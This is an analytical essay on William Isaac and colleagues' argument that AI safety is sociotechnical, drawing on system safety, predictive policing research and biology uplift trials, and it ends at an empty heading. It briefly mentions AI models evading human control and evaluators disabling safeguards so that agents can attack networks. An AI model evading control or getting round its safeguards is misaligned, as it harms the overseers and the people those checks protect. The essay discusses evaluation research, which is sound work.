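# William Isaac's case that AI safety must be sociotechnical

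## William Isaac and what he means by sociotechnical safety

William Isaac is a political scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, who studies how artificial intelligence affects society and how institutions should govern it. He and his colleagues hold that testing an AI system alone can't establish whether it is safe, because whether it harms people depends partly on who uses it, for what purpose and under which institutions. They call this a sociotechnical approach to safety. They criticize model-centric safety, which judges safety only from a system's technical parts and outputs, such as its data, its architecture and its answers to test prompts.

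The position draws on two older bodies of work. The social study of technology contributes the idea of a sociotechnical system, and safety engineering contributes the observation that a machine can crash even when all its parts work.

### Career and authorship

Isaac took a master's degree in public policy at George Mason University and a doctorate in political science at Michigan State University, which he completed in 2018 with a dissertation on policing and crime prediction. Before joining DeepMind, he also held a fellowship from the Open Society Foundations, a philanthropic network, and worked as a research consultant for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG). Truth commissions, international criminal tribunals and human rights organisations have used HRDAG's statistical work. Isaac sat on its advisory board from 2021 to 2025. When he was appointed, he praised the group for combining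 new methods of data analysis with traditional human rights advocacy (HRDAG, 2021).

By 2020 he was a senior research scientist on DeepMind's Ethics and Society team, working on fairness and governance. Some biographies still give that title, including *William Isaac*, his page on the website of GovAI, a research organisation that lists him as an affiliate. But a June 2026 copy of his profile gives his post as Principal Scientist.

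Little of the published argument is Isaac's alone. The exceptions include his dissertation and a lecture at the Simons Foundation. The lecture announcement, Simons Foundation's *Algorithmic Fairness from a Sociotechnical Lens*, contrasts the AI of books and films with systems already in use, which had shown a potential for acute harm to historically marginalised people. Isaac also speaks for himself in interviews, such as a recorded conversation with the philosopher Jonathan Rowson about the risks of an algorithmic society (Isaac and Rowson (2020), in *Can an algorithmic society be ethical?*). His best-known policing study, on Oakland, is joint work. The fullest statement of the safety argument, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), has thirteen authors, all from Google DeepMind, with Isaac listed last, so its definitions and claims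 belong to the whole group.

The lecture's concern with marginalised people is typical of AI ethics, the research community that formed around observed harms such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. A separate community, AI safety, formed around accidents, misuse and loss of control of advanced systems. The two communities were already separate when the philosopher Iason Gabriel, later one of Isaac's co-authors, joined DeepMind in 2017, according to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*. Weidinger and colleagues attribute the separation to perceived differences in how the two communities acquire knowledge and how soon they expect the harms to occur, and they offer their own framework as common ground. "AI safety" can also mean the absence of unacceptable harm from AI, whatever its source, and "sociotechnical safety" refers to safety in this wider sense.

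### What a sociotechnical system is

A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people and institutions needed to make it work as intended. The DeepMind group took this definition from *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019). That paper had brought it into machine learning from science and technology studies, the field that examines how technology and society shape each other.

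Selbst and colleagues were criticising abstraction, a habit computer scientists learn early in their training. Abstraction means treating a program as a black box, described completely by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them. This is useful because it lets an engineer apply the same classification method to loan applicants, job candidates and criminal defendants without knowing much about banks, employers or courts. Researchers who wanted fairer algorithms still treated the program as a black box and tried to make fairness one of its properties. Selbst and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", because fairness and justice belong to whole social systems, such as employment or criminal justice, and a technical tool is only one part of such a system.

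They describe three places where an analyst can draw the boundary. The narrowest, the algorithmic frame, covers only how well a model captures the relation between data and labels, and fairness cannot be defined within it. The data frame adds the inputs and outputs, so a researcher can compare results across demographic groups or correct a skewed training set. Most research on fair machine learning stopped there. The sociotechnical frame also includes the people and institutions that act on the output.

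Their main example is the risk score that some American courts use before trial to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear. A judge then decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. The judge may defer to the score, ignore it, or depart from it more often for some defendants than for others.

The narrower frames can miss disparities that arise from how people use a tool. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 20 of every 100 defendants in each of two racial groups, so its outputs show no disparity. If the judge follows every such recommendation for one group but overrules half of them for the other, the court detains 20 in 100 from the first group and 10 in 100 from the second, though no score has changed. Even if the developer had rigorously proved the tool's fairness guarantee, that proof would not be a reliable guide to who goes to jail.

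Moving a tool to a new setting raises a related problem, which Selbst and colleagues call the portability trap. When an employer screens CVs, wrongly passing a weak candidate leads to an extra interview, while wrongly rejecting a good one ends that person's chance at the job. In a criminal court, wrongly flagging a defendant as high-risk can keep that person locked up. A definition of fairness that weighs the two kinds of error suitably for hiring may weigh them badly for bail, and the right weighting cannot be determined mathematically.

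All of this concerns fairness. Safety is a different property and needs a separate argument, which the DeepMind group found in engineering.

### System safety and the loss of Mars Polar Lander

Safety engineers traditionally assessed a machine by working out how each component or step might fail, then adding up the results. Weidinger and colleagues associate this component-based approach with industries that handled hazardous materials in confined settings, and consider it unfit for systems in which software and people interact freely. The alternative is system safety, the branch of safety engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in the interaction of parts, people and organisations, as well as in broken parts. Their main authority for it is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

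In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2016) begins her argument by separating safety from reliability. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. Leveson shows that either can exist without the other. A chemical plant may make its product reliably while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood. An operator who breaks procedure is unreliable but sometimes prevents an accident by doing so.

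Leveson's example of an accident without a failed part is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that launched in January 1999. Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground. The flight software had to stop the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the craft might overturn. The sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during descent. Engineers knew about this noise, but the software requirements did not describe it and the software's designers did not allow for it. According to Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, the software probably began to use the sensor data at an altitude of 40 metres, registered the earlier noise as a landing and cut the engines. The craft would then have fallen and struck the surface at 22 metres per second.

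This is the most likely sequence, but the cause of the loss remains unknown. The claim that nothing failed is also open to dispute. Leveson reports that the software was under a general requirement to guard against premature touchdown signals, so a strict reader could say that it did not meet its specification. However, the specification did not mention the particular noise that the legs would make. Her practical lesson holds either way. The danger came from the combination of the legs and the software, and an engineer could have tested the legs alone, and the software against the signals its designers had in mind, and found both sound.

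Mars Polar Lander had no users, so that case alone cannot show that the argument applies to people. Leveson extends it to them with other accidents, such as the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* outside Zeebrugge, which killed 193 people. The ship sailed with its bow doors open. Separate decisions about ship design, harbour design, docking procedure and scheduling contributed to this, and the people who made them did not know how their choices affected one another's. Each decision could look correct in its own narrow setting. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of a system and that engineers must control it at that level.

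AI developers mostly start with the model rather than a particular use of it. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. Developers of the most advanced AI models typically ask about dangers that aren't tied to any one application, such as whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. McDermid and colleagues call the engineers' work downstream safety and the developers' work upstream safety.

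### Three claims of different strength

"Safety is sociotechnical" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about it comes from confusing them. The most modest version is that model tests are necessary, but a system that passes them may still be unsafe. A stronger version is that tests are insufficient because context determines whether a capability causes harm. The strongest is that safety is not a property of a model at all, so the question "is this model safe?" has no answer until somebody specifies a setting.

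One can accept the modest version, that any finite set of test prompts misses some failures, without accepting the others. A developer who thought this was the whole problem would write more prompts. But if context matters, more prompts will not be enough, because part of what determines the outcome is absent from the test. The model's own traits still matter, and one model may be safer than another in the same hospital because it makes fewer errors.

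Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation, which tests what an AI system or one of its components does in isolation, "critical, but insufficient", and they would add studies of users and of society at large. They also argue that safety depends on context, comparing a model that provides access to news with one that helps people with creative work. The same test for false statements can be used on both, but an error rate that is tolerable for the creative tool may be too high for the news service, whose readers take what they read as true.

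Isaac and his co-authors think safety depends partly on the model. They write that human and systemic factors "co-determine" the risk along with technical ones. They also treat capability tests as a proxy that can help predict harm, and give developers the primary responsibility for evaluating the systems they build. They go further when discussing the benefits of their approach, where they write that "context determines whether or not an AI system is safe". Taken literally, this would mean the model has no effect on safety, but the rest of the paper doesn't support that reading.

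The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest claim in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue mainly from misuse, and their central example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or plant malicious software. A phishing email may say only that a deadline is near and that the recipient should open a link. Marketing departments and project managers send such messages every day. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model writing the email does not have access to, so the model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

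Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in biology, where most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask a model are ordinary bioengineering questions, and in disinformation. Even a model that never stated a falsehood could summarise true news stories for a propagandist, who would then add a misleading frame. They cite research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

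Their argument is more limited than their essay's title suggests. They accept that some material, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, is harmful however it is used, and that models should refuse to produce it. They think their argument applies less strongly to bias, accidents and several other kinds of failure. They also see some value in red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

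Narayanan and Kapoor differ from the DeepMind group most clearly in what they recommend. Weidinger and colleagues want a wider set of evaluations, with the developer's own tests as an early indicator of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences against misuse to be outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They also want outside parties to lead red teaming and use it to learn what new things attackers can do, since the answer to whether someone can misuse a model "is always yes". Selbst and colleagues had already taken an equally strong position on fairness. The DeepMind group adopted their definition of a sociotechnical system but did not draw the corresponding conclusion about safety.

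*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, accepts many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but objects to their blanket statement. It argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the setting, and that deciding which belongs where takes case-by-case judgement. This seems right, and the phishing example suggests why. The example depends on a model that writes one email and has no information about the rest of the scheme. But Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine an AI system that carries out a whole attack, from searching social media profiles to taking over the account and hiding the traces. Such a system would have most of the missing context, so training it to refuse could stop an attack without also blocking legitimate marketing emails.

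## How police practice shapes a crime-prediction model

Before he joined DeepMind, Isaac studied predictive policing, the use of statistical models to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. The models learn from police records, which include a crime only if an officer sees it or somebody reports it. The records therefore partly reflect where officers patrol and how much residents trust them, so a department's habits can shape even a model that uses no data on race or income. If officers patrol where the model predicts crime, its forecasts can also affect the records it later learns from, creating a feedback loop.

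### The Oakland study

Bias in police records is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of crimes to compare them with. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum, then the lead statistician at HRDAG, and William Isaac found a partial way round this for drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared the Oakland police's drug-crime records with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, in which a sample of Americans report their own drug use. The survey doesn't cover individual Oakland streets, so they combined it with a synthetic population, an artificial list of residents whose demographic make-up matches the real city's. This let them estimate the number of drug users in each square of a grid laid over the city.

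On the survey-based map, drug use spread across the whole city, roughly in line with population, but drug arrests clustered around West Oakland and International Boulevard. These two areas, where most residents were non-white and low-income, had about 200 times more drug arrests than areas outside the clusters.

Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of predictive policing software. It forecast the rate of drug crime in each square for every day of 2011, and they counted how often it would have flagged each square for extra patrols. It mostly flagged squares where police were already recording drug crime. Police who followed its forecasts would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about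 equal across the groups.

Oakland's police never patrolled from these maps. They considered predictive policing but rejected it, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*. The comparison also places drug users at their home addresses, which isn't always where they use or buy drugs. Lum responds in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that most people take drugs indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession. Street dealing could still explain some of the gap between the two maps, but it would have to be extraordinarily concentrated to explain the full 200-fold difference.

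### The formula and the feedback loop

PredPol's founders adapted their algorithm from models of earthquake aftershocks, on the idea that one burglary makes another nearby more likely for a while. It divides a city into cells and estimates a crime rate for each. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, his doctoral dissertation, sets out the formula:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

λₙ(t) is the predicted rate of crime in cell n at time t. The background rate, μₙ, is the cell's usual level, which the model estimates from past records. The sum adds a temporary increase for each earlier recorded crime in the cell, where tᵢ is the time of that crime. θ is the total number of further crimes the model predicts one crime will set off, and ω determines how quickly the effect fades. If θ were 0.2 and ω were 0.1 per day, a burglary would add 0.02 crimes a day to the predicted rate at first and about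 0.007 a day ten days later.

Both parts of the formula depend on recorded crime, and neither accounts for how many officers were in the cell looking for it. Suppose areas A and B have equal amounts of crime, but police record 12 crimes a day in A and 10 in B because they have always patrolled A more heavily. The model ranks A higher, so the department sends its extra patrol there. With more officers present, police record 20% more crime in A, and its count rises to 14.4. The ratio of A's count to B's has grown from 1.2 to 1.44, even though no more crimes were committed. If crime in B then rises and its count reaches 13, the patrol still goes to A, although 13 would have exceeded A's original count.

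Lum and Isaac simulated the same process with the Oakland data. Each day they raised the number of crimes observed in flagged squares by 20% and added the extra crimes to the records used for later forecasts. The predicted gap between flagged and unflagged squares grew wider than in a run without the extra crimes. They assumed the 20% figure because they had no measurement of how much more crime Oakland officers would find. The simulation also leaves out deterrence. If a patrol frightens offenders away, A's count might fall below 12, and the loop would correct the original disparity instead of enlarging it.

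### Drug crime and reported crime

PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime. This matters because drug offences, unlike burglaries, rarely have a victim who calls the police, so records of them depend heavily on where officers look. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) argue that most predictive policing software uses crimes reported by the public, so any feedback loop would draw patrols towards places where residents were asking for help. Jeffrey Brantingham and George Mohler co-founded PredPol, as the published version of their paper discloses.

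Lum replied that she and Isaac had chosen drug crime because the health survey gave them something to compare it with, and that their argument applied to any police data that records crime unevenly. Isaac adds in his dissertation that a PredPol lobbyist's emails to the San Francisco police had listed drug crime among the software's predictions. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) later identified four agencies that had used PredPol to predict drug crimes between 2018 and 2021. The company said it advised clients against this but left the choice to them.

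So departments could, and sometimes did, use the software in the way the Oakland study imagined. But the loop may not be as strong for burglary. It depends on extra patrols adding crimes to the records, and an officer driving past a house will seldom discover a break-in that its owner wouldn't have reported. Brantingham and his co-authors largely concede that the concern applies to other kinds of data, writing that "pessimism may be warranted" if a model's data came from arrests or from offences that officers have discretion over.

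Victims' reports are also incomplete, and it is unclear which groups report crime less often. Isaac cites a study covering 1973 to 2005 that found non-white victims were less likely to go to the police. The Markup cites federal figures showing that white victims of violent crime are less likely to report it than Black or Latino victims. A model trained on reported crime could lead police to send too few or too many patrols to minority neighbourhoods, depending on which pattern holds in a given city.

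### From biased data to incentives

In 2016 Isaac mostly treated the problem as one of data. Isaac and Lum's slides on the Oakland study, *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), express this as "Algorithms = Models + Data". But he was already interested in what police departments wanted from the software. He told Mic that they basically used it "as a tool to validate police decisions" (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*).

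The dissertation's first essay retells the Oakland study, and its second concerns Goodhart's law. The law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. Sometimes the measure stops tracking the goal. In other cases, which Isaac calls adversarial Goodhart effects, people manipulate the measure because their careers depend on it. Police have had reason to manipulate crime figures since the 1990s, when New York introduced CompStat, a system of weekly meetings at which commanders answer for those figures. Isaac cites a survey in which commanders who retired after CompStat's introduction reported more pressure to downgrade serious crimes than earlier retirees did. He also cites journalists who found that the Los Angeles police had downgraded more than 14,000 violent crimes since 2005.

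Isaac tested whether PredPol's arrival in Los Angeles had encouraged more of this, using a method from research on election fraud. In large, honest counts, each last digit from 0 to 9 should appear about equally often, but people who invent numbers tend to favour some digits, often low ones. He applied the test to reported property crimes in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) that had tried the software. During the trials, the last digits departed significantly from an even spread in two months in Foothill, one month in Southwest and none in North Hollywood.

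Isaac calls this partial evidence, and it is weak. The test works only if the counts are large. His data cover about 1.7 million crimes over eight years in 1,135 small reporting districts, an average of roughly 15 crimes of all kinds per district per month. Many monthly counts of property crime must have been in single figures, and then a low last digit may just mean there was little crime. A second analysis tracked over time how far the last digits departed from an even spread. It found no significant change during the trials, and an upward trend afterwards only in North Hollywood. Isaac describes this trend as significant at the 5% level, but his table shows significance only at the 10% level. He also had no divisions without PredPol for comparison, so he couldn't have tied the trend to the software in any case.

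In the essay, Isaac shifts his attention from skewed police records to the incentives of the officers who write them. In the Oakland study, the algorithm reproduces the skew in the records, which suggests that better data would help. But if officers distort their reports because managers reward falling numbers, new reports will soon skew even a cleaned data set. Isaac writes that even a "fair" algorithm would leave open how it affects people's incentives.

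His third essay extends this to officers on patrol. He draws on psychological studies of how people rely on search engines to suggest that officers may let a map replace part of their own judgement and then no longer know which of their beliefs came from it. If so, a "human in the loop", a person who reviews the machine's recommendations, would be a poor safeguard. Isaac proposes treating computers, devices and people as one interconnected system, which is close to the sociotechnical frame of Selbst and colleagues and to the view of accidents in system safety.

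### The Los Angeles experiment

The best field evidence comes from the same three divisions. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers there received daily maps with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Either PredPol's algorithm or a police analyst chose the boxes, with the choice between them randomized by day, and the officers weren't told which. The software targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) first reported the trial's effects on crime. Brantingham and his co-authors later analyzed the arrests from the trial.

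Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial make-up of those arrested on analyst days and algorithm days. But police made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes on algorithm days (326) as on analyst days (169), after an adjustment for unequal numbers of days in one division. Arrests of Black people were also higher, at 182 compared with 82. The algorithm's boxes contained about twice as much recorded crime too, so arrests per crime were level in two divisions and lower in Foothill. They conclude that the algorithm was better at finding crime and did not bias arrests.

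Their data fit that conclusion but can't establish it. Black people made up 49% of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 56% in the algorithm's. There were so few arrests that, by a rough calculation, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 2 percentage points to a rise of 17. Results for whole divisions are even weaker evidence, because only 3% to 6% of arrests took place inside the boxes. The adjustment for crime relies on recorded crime, which is the measure in dispute.

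The design also makes a feedback loop hard to see. The analysts and the algorithm both worked from the division's crime history, which included records from analyst days and algorithm days, so a distortion caused by the algorithm's patrols could have spread to the analysts' maps. The trial compares two ways of using police records and, as Brantingham and his co-authors acknowledge, can't show whether arrests in Los Angeles were biased to begin with.

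Isaac made some of these criticisms in his dissertation, including the point that failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. He also objected that the analysis combined arrests for every kind of offence, when the software forecast only three. He reanalysed the figures, dividing each racial group's arrests by its population. He reported a highly significant result for Black arrests inside the boxes but not for Latino or white arrests, and concluded that PredPol may have amplified Black arrests in all three divisions.

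This reanalysis has a serious flaw. Isaac used a chi-squared test, which needs the number of events that occurred, but he appears to have entered arrests per 100,000 residents. Foothill had few Black residents, so its 2 arrests of Black people on analyst days and 9 on algorithm days became much larger numbers. His chi-squared value for these arrests was 15.7, while the original counts give about 1.3, which is far from significant. Even with the correct counts, the test would have shown only whether the change differed between divisions.

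He also compared arrest rates before and after PredPol's arrival, grouping neighbourhoods by how much crime police had recorded there. In the quarter of each division's neighbourhoods with the most recorded crime, Black arrest rates rose by between 38% and 56%. But white arrest rates in the same group of Foothill neighbourhoods rose by about as much, and he again had no divisions without PredPol for comparison. The text also gives identical before-and-after rates for two divisions, so at least one pair must be wrong. The dissertation raises a good question about how officers respond to a forecast, but its Los Angeles figures are not enough to answer it.

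### What PredPol predicted in practice

Outside researchers had little chance to examine the company's real forecasts until reporters found millions of them on an unsecured server. The Markup (2021), an American news organisation that investigates technology, and the website Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million predictions sent to 38 police agencies between 2018 and 2021. Lum and Isaac were among the experts who reviewed a draft of the method.

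In at least 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, the most heavily targeted neighbourhoods had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. In at least 28, the least targeted neighbourhoods had a larger share of white residents. The correlation between the number of predictions and the Black share of the population was usually weak, with a median of 0.16, and several places didn't follow the pattern at all. PredPol replied that its software had no demographic data and that people in the targeted areas reported more crime.

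The leaked forecasts can't settle that argument, because The Markup had no independent estimate of crime like the one Lum and Isaac built for Oakland. They do show where the software predicted crime in places that had bought it. PredPol's founders had found similar disparities. In a 2018 paper on Indianapolis, they calculated that the algorithm would have given Latino residents two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and they acknowledged that such software could create a feedback loop. They devised a version that distributed patrols more evenly, but it was less accurate. The company did not adopt it, saying it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims.

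Even a skewed forecast can create a feedback loop only if officers act on it, and there is little evidence about whether they did. In the 11 places that released arrest data, The Markup found no strong link between predictions and arrests. Nearly every department refused to say how officers had responded to the predictions. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, show that officers visited fewer than 2% of the predicted locations, though the records may be incomplete. A police sergeant in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said that his department never passed the predictions on to individual officers.

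The Markup also checked the accuracy of the Plainfield predictions. Its reporters excluded every location an officer had visited, since a patrol might have prevented the predicted crime (*How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software*, 2023). Fewer than 0.5% of the remaining 23,631 predictions matched a reported crime, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023). Plainfield is one small city, and a low score is partly to be expected when each forecast covers a single block during a single shift. Plainfield also lacks a benchmark like the analysts' maps in the Los Angeles trial.

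By then PredPol, which had renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, was due to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot-detection system ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and began acquiring its patents and customers, as Techdirt's *ShotSpotter Looking To Compound Bad Cop Tech Ideas* reported. According to Momi, SoundThinking has since built Geolitica's software into its policing products.

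## The argument that testing a model alone cannot show it is safe

In the policing studies, the harm a forecast could do depended on how police had gathered the records and whether officers followed the map. Weidinger and colleagues make a similar argument about generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. The argument has three steps:

- Tests of a model measure a proxy for harm. People experience the harm itself elsewhere, when they use the system or live with its effects.
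- Harm emerges from technical, human and structural factors together, such as a model's errors, its users' habits and the institutions around them.
- Anyone who wants to know whether the system is safe must therefore study the context as well as the model.

The conclusion depends most on the claim about interacting factors, which comes from Leveson's system safety. Suppose the harm to expect from a model depends on both the model and the context. A test of the model alone can then show that it is safe only if the expected harm is low in every context where people will use it. This is true of some dangers. For example, a model that can't write working code won't write a computer virus for anybody. A test can also show that a model is dangerous if the expected harm is high in almost every context. But if a model does a lot of harm in some contexts and little in others, testing it alone can't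 show whether it is safe.

### Misinformation at three layers

Researchers cannot observe bias or misinformation directly, so they choose something they can count and treat it as a measure, which may be a poor one. For example, one test of harmful stereotyping scored how strongly language models associated certain pairs of words, but some pairs, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", were innocuous. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluating generative AI is therefore a problem of social science measurement, and that people with different perspectives should help decide what the concepts mean.

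Better word pairs would improve that test, but the test would still involve no users. Weidinger and colleagues therefore add two layers to capability evaluation, each taking in more context. A human interaction evaluation studies what people can do with the system and what happens to them when they use it. A systemic impact evaluation studies the system's effects on society, the economy or the natural environment. Researchers can work on all three layers at once. For example, an economist can estimate a chatbot's effect on jobs from the history of a similar technology while engineers are still checking the training data.

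Isaac and his coauthors use misinformation as their main example. At the capability layer, researchers measure how often a system's statements are false, for instance by checking them against Wikipedia. But that rate isn't a reliable measure of how often people are misled. Hardly anyone will believe a video of a cat scuba diving, while a genuine photograph can deceive people if someone presents it as evidence for a false claim.

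Human interaction evaluations test whether people are fooled. Experimenters ask participants to tell real material from synthetic, or measure whether reading synthetic material changes their political views. Such studies can reveal problems with safety measures that seem sound. For example, labelling some content as fake can make people more likely to believe unlabelled content. Most of that evidence predates generative AI, and Weidinger and colleagues call for researchers to repeat the tests with AI-generated content.

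The systemic layer covers what happens when such material spreads. In May 2023 an AI-generated image led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon, and the US stock market briefly fell. Testing the image generator could have shown that it made convincing pictures of explosions, but the fall in share prices also depended on editors publishing the story and traders believing it.

### What researchers were measuring in 2023

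Few researchers were studying these wider effects when the framework appeared. Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most were capability evaluations, and 75% assessed text. Only four assessed audio and none assessed video. Tests for harmful video existed, but nobody had yet applied them to generative AI.

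Even the most popular subjects had large gaps. The survey included 83 evaluations of representation harms, such as stereotyping, but 60 of them covered only text and 17% concerned bias about binary gender and occupation. Several tests of discrimination considered only binary gender or skin colour, leaving out age, religion, disability and social class.

Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), again including Isaac, searched more systematically for *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*. They looked through academic databases, policy organisations' websites and developers' technical documents for work published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023, and found more than 200 evaluations and much the same gaps. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025), with Isaac as last author, reports that fewer than 6% of the evaluations accounted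 for human interaction with AI and fewer than 10% considered broader context.

Those percentages also describe the field in December 2023, so the later papers can't show whether the balance has since changed. Counting papers is also a crude method, because benchmarks would probably outnumber field studies even if researchers had their priorities right. A benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) is easy to run again on each new model, while a field study needs participants and time. The survey is most informative where it found no evaluations, as with video, because without any, nobody could have measured the risk.

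### A laboratory trial with novices

A better way to test the argument is to compare a model's benchmark scores with what people can do when they use it, and biology allows this comparison. Developers and governments worry that AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. To assess that risk, they have relied partly on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. Later models have also scored far above the experts. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam answered 52% of the questions correctly, tying for third place among 13 models, while human experts answered 21.1% correctly.

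Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models like o3 helped beginners do the physical work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave half of them only internet access. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked without instruction on tasks that modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

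Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

This doesn't show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. After the trial, Hong and colleagues devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated a typical improvement of about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped a little, but much less than their test scores had led people to expect.

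The users were part of the reason. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

But the models also made mistakes. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. They focused on a step before the bench work in the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right fragments and a method for joining them. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as asking for the correct materials, but many had asked for several fragments, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong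 ones. By the new count, only 29 people had both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, so hands-on skill was a smaller obstacle than it had seemed.

This complicates the sociotechnical reading of the trial. Choosing fragments is a computational problem, so a capability evaluation of that step could have found the weakness without any participants. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. But the 2025 models performed badly on poorly written prompts, so how often they gave bad advice depended partly on who was asking. A benchmark with expertly written questions would miss this.

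Adding human users to a test doesn't always change the result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices similar models but set them written questions and computer tasks, including the VCT. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Models working alone often did better than the novices using AI.

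Both experiments were human interaction evaluations, but their results differed. Zhang and colleagues measured answers, while Hong and colleagues measured laboratory work with cells and DNA. The comparison suggests that how closely the measured outcome resembles the harm can matter as much as whether people take part. It supports the claim that test scores are proxies more clearly than the claim that context determines whether a model is safe, because model errors also contributed to the poor laboratory results.

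### Capabilities that are dangerous almost anywhere

The trial measured how much AI helped a typical beginner. A developer releasing a model to the public may care more about the most capable person who would misuse it. If one user in 100,000 wanted to cause mass harm, a service with 100 million users would have 1,000 such users. Most might fail, but the developer can't choose the contexts in which the model is used, and a single one could lead to mass harm. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

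The strongest objection to the sociotechnical argument is that some capabilities are so dangerous that finding them in a model should be enough to justify precautions, without waiting for a study of its users. This objection is even stronger for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. An agent that can break into a company's network unaided doesn't need a skilled user, so the difficulties that held back the novices in the laboratory would offer little protection.

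To find out the most an agent can do, evaluators may turn off its safeguards and have it attack an undefended network. Success shows that the agent has the capability, but whether an attacker could use it against a real company also depends on who has access, whether the safeguards hold and how quickly defenders respond. Weidinger and colleagues would evaluate context as well as capability. For dangerous biological information, they would test whether a model can produce it, then how hard it is for people to use it maliciously, and finally how a resulting biological hazard might spread.

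Their framework is less clear about what to do before those answers are available. They describe capability evaluation as an early indicator, but an early indicator of a possible catastrophe may be reason enough to delay a release. The existence of safeguards is not much reassurance, because 89.6% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting relevant information despite them.

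The objection therefore shows that a capability evaluation can sometimes justify action by itself, but not that it can show a model to be safe. Such tests come closest to showing safety when a model scores poorly on them. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, wrote in a 2026 essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that until recently companies could use biology benchmarks to help rule out risks because models scored below experts. Models now score above experts on most of them, so the benchmarks no longer provide that assurance. The argument for studying people has therefore become stronger as models have improved.

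### Late evidence and uncertain causes

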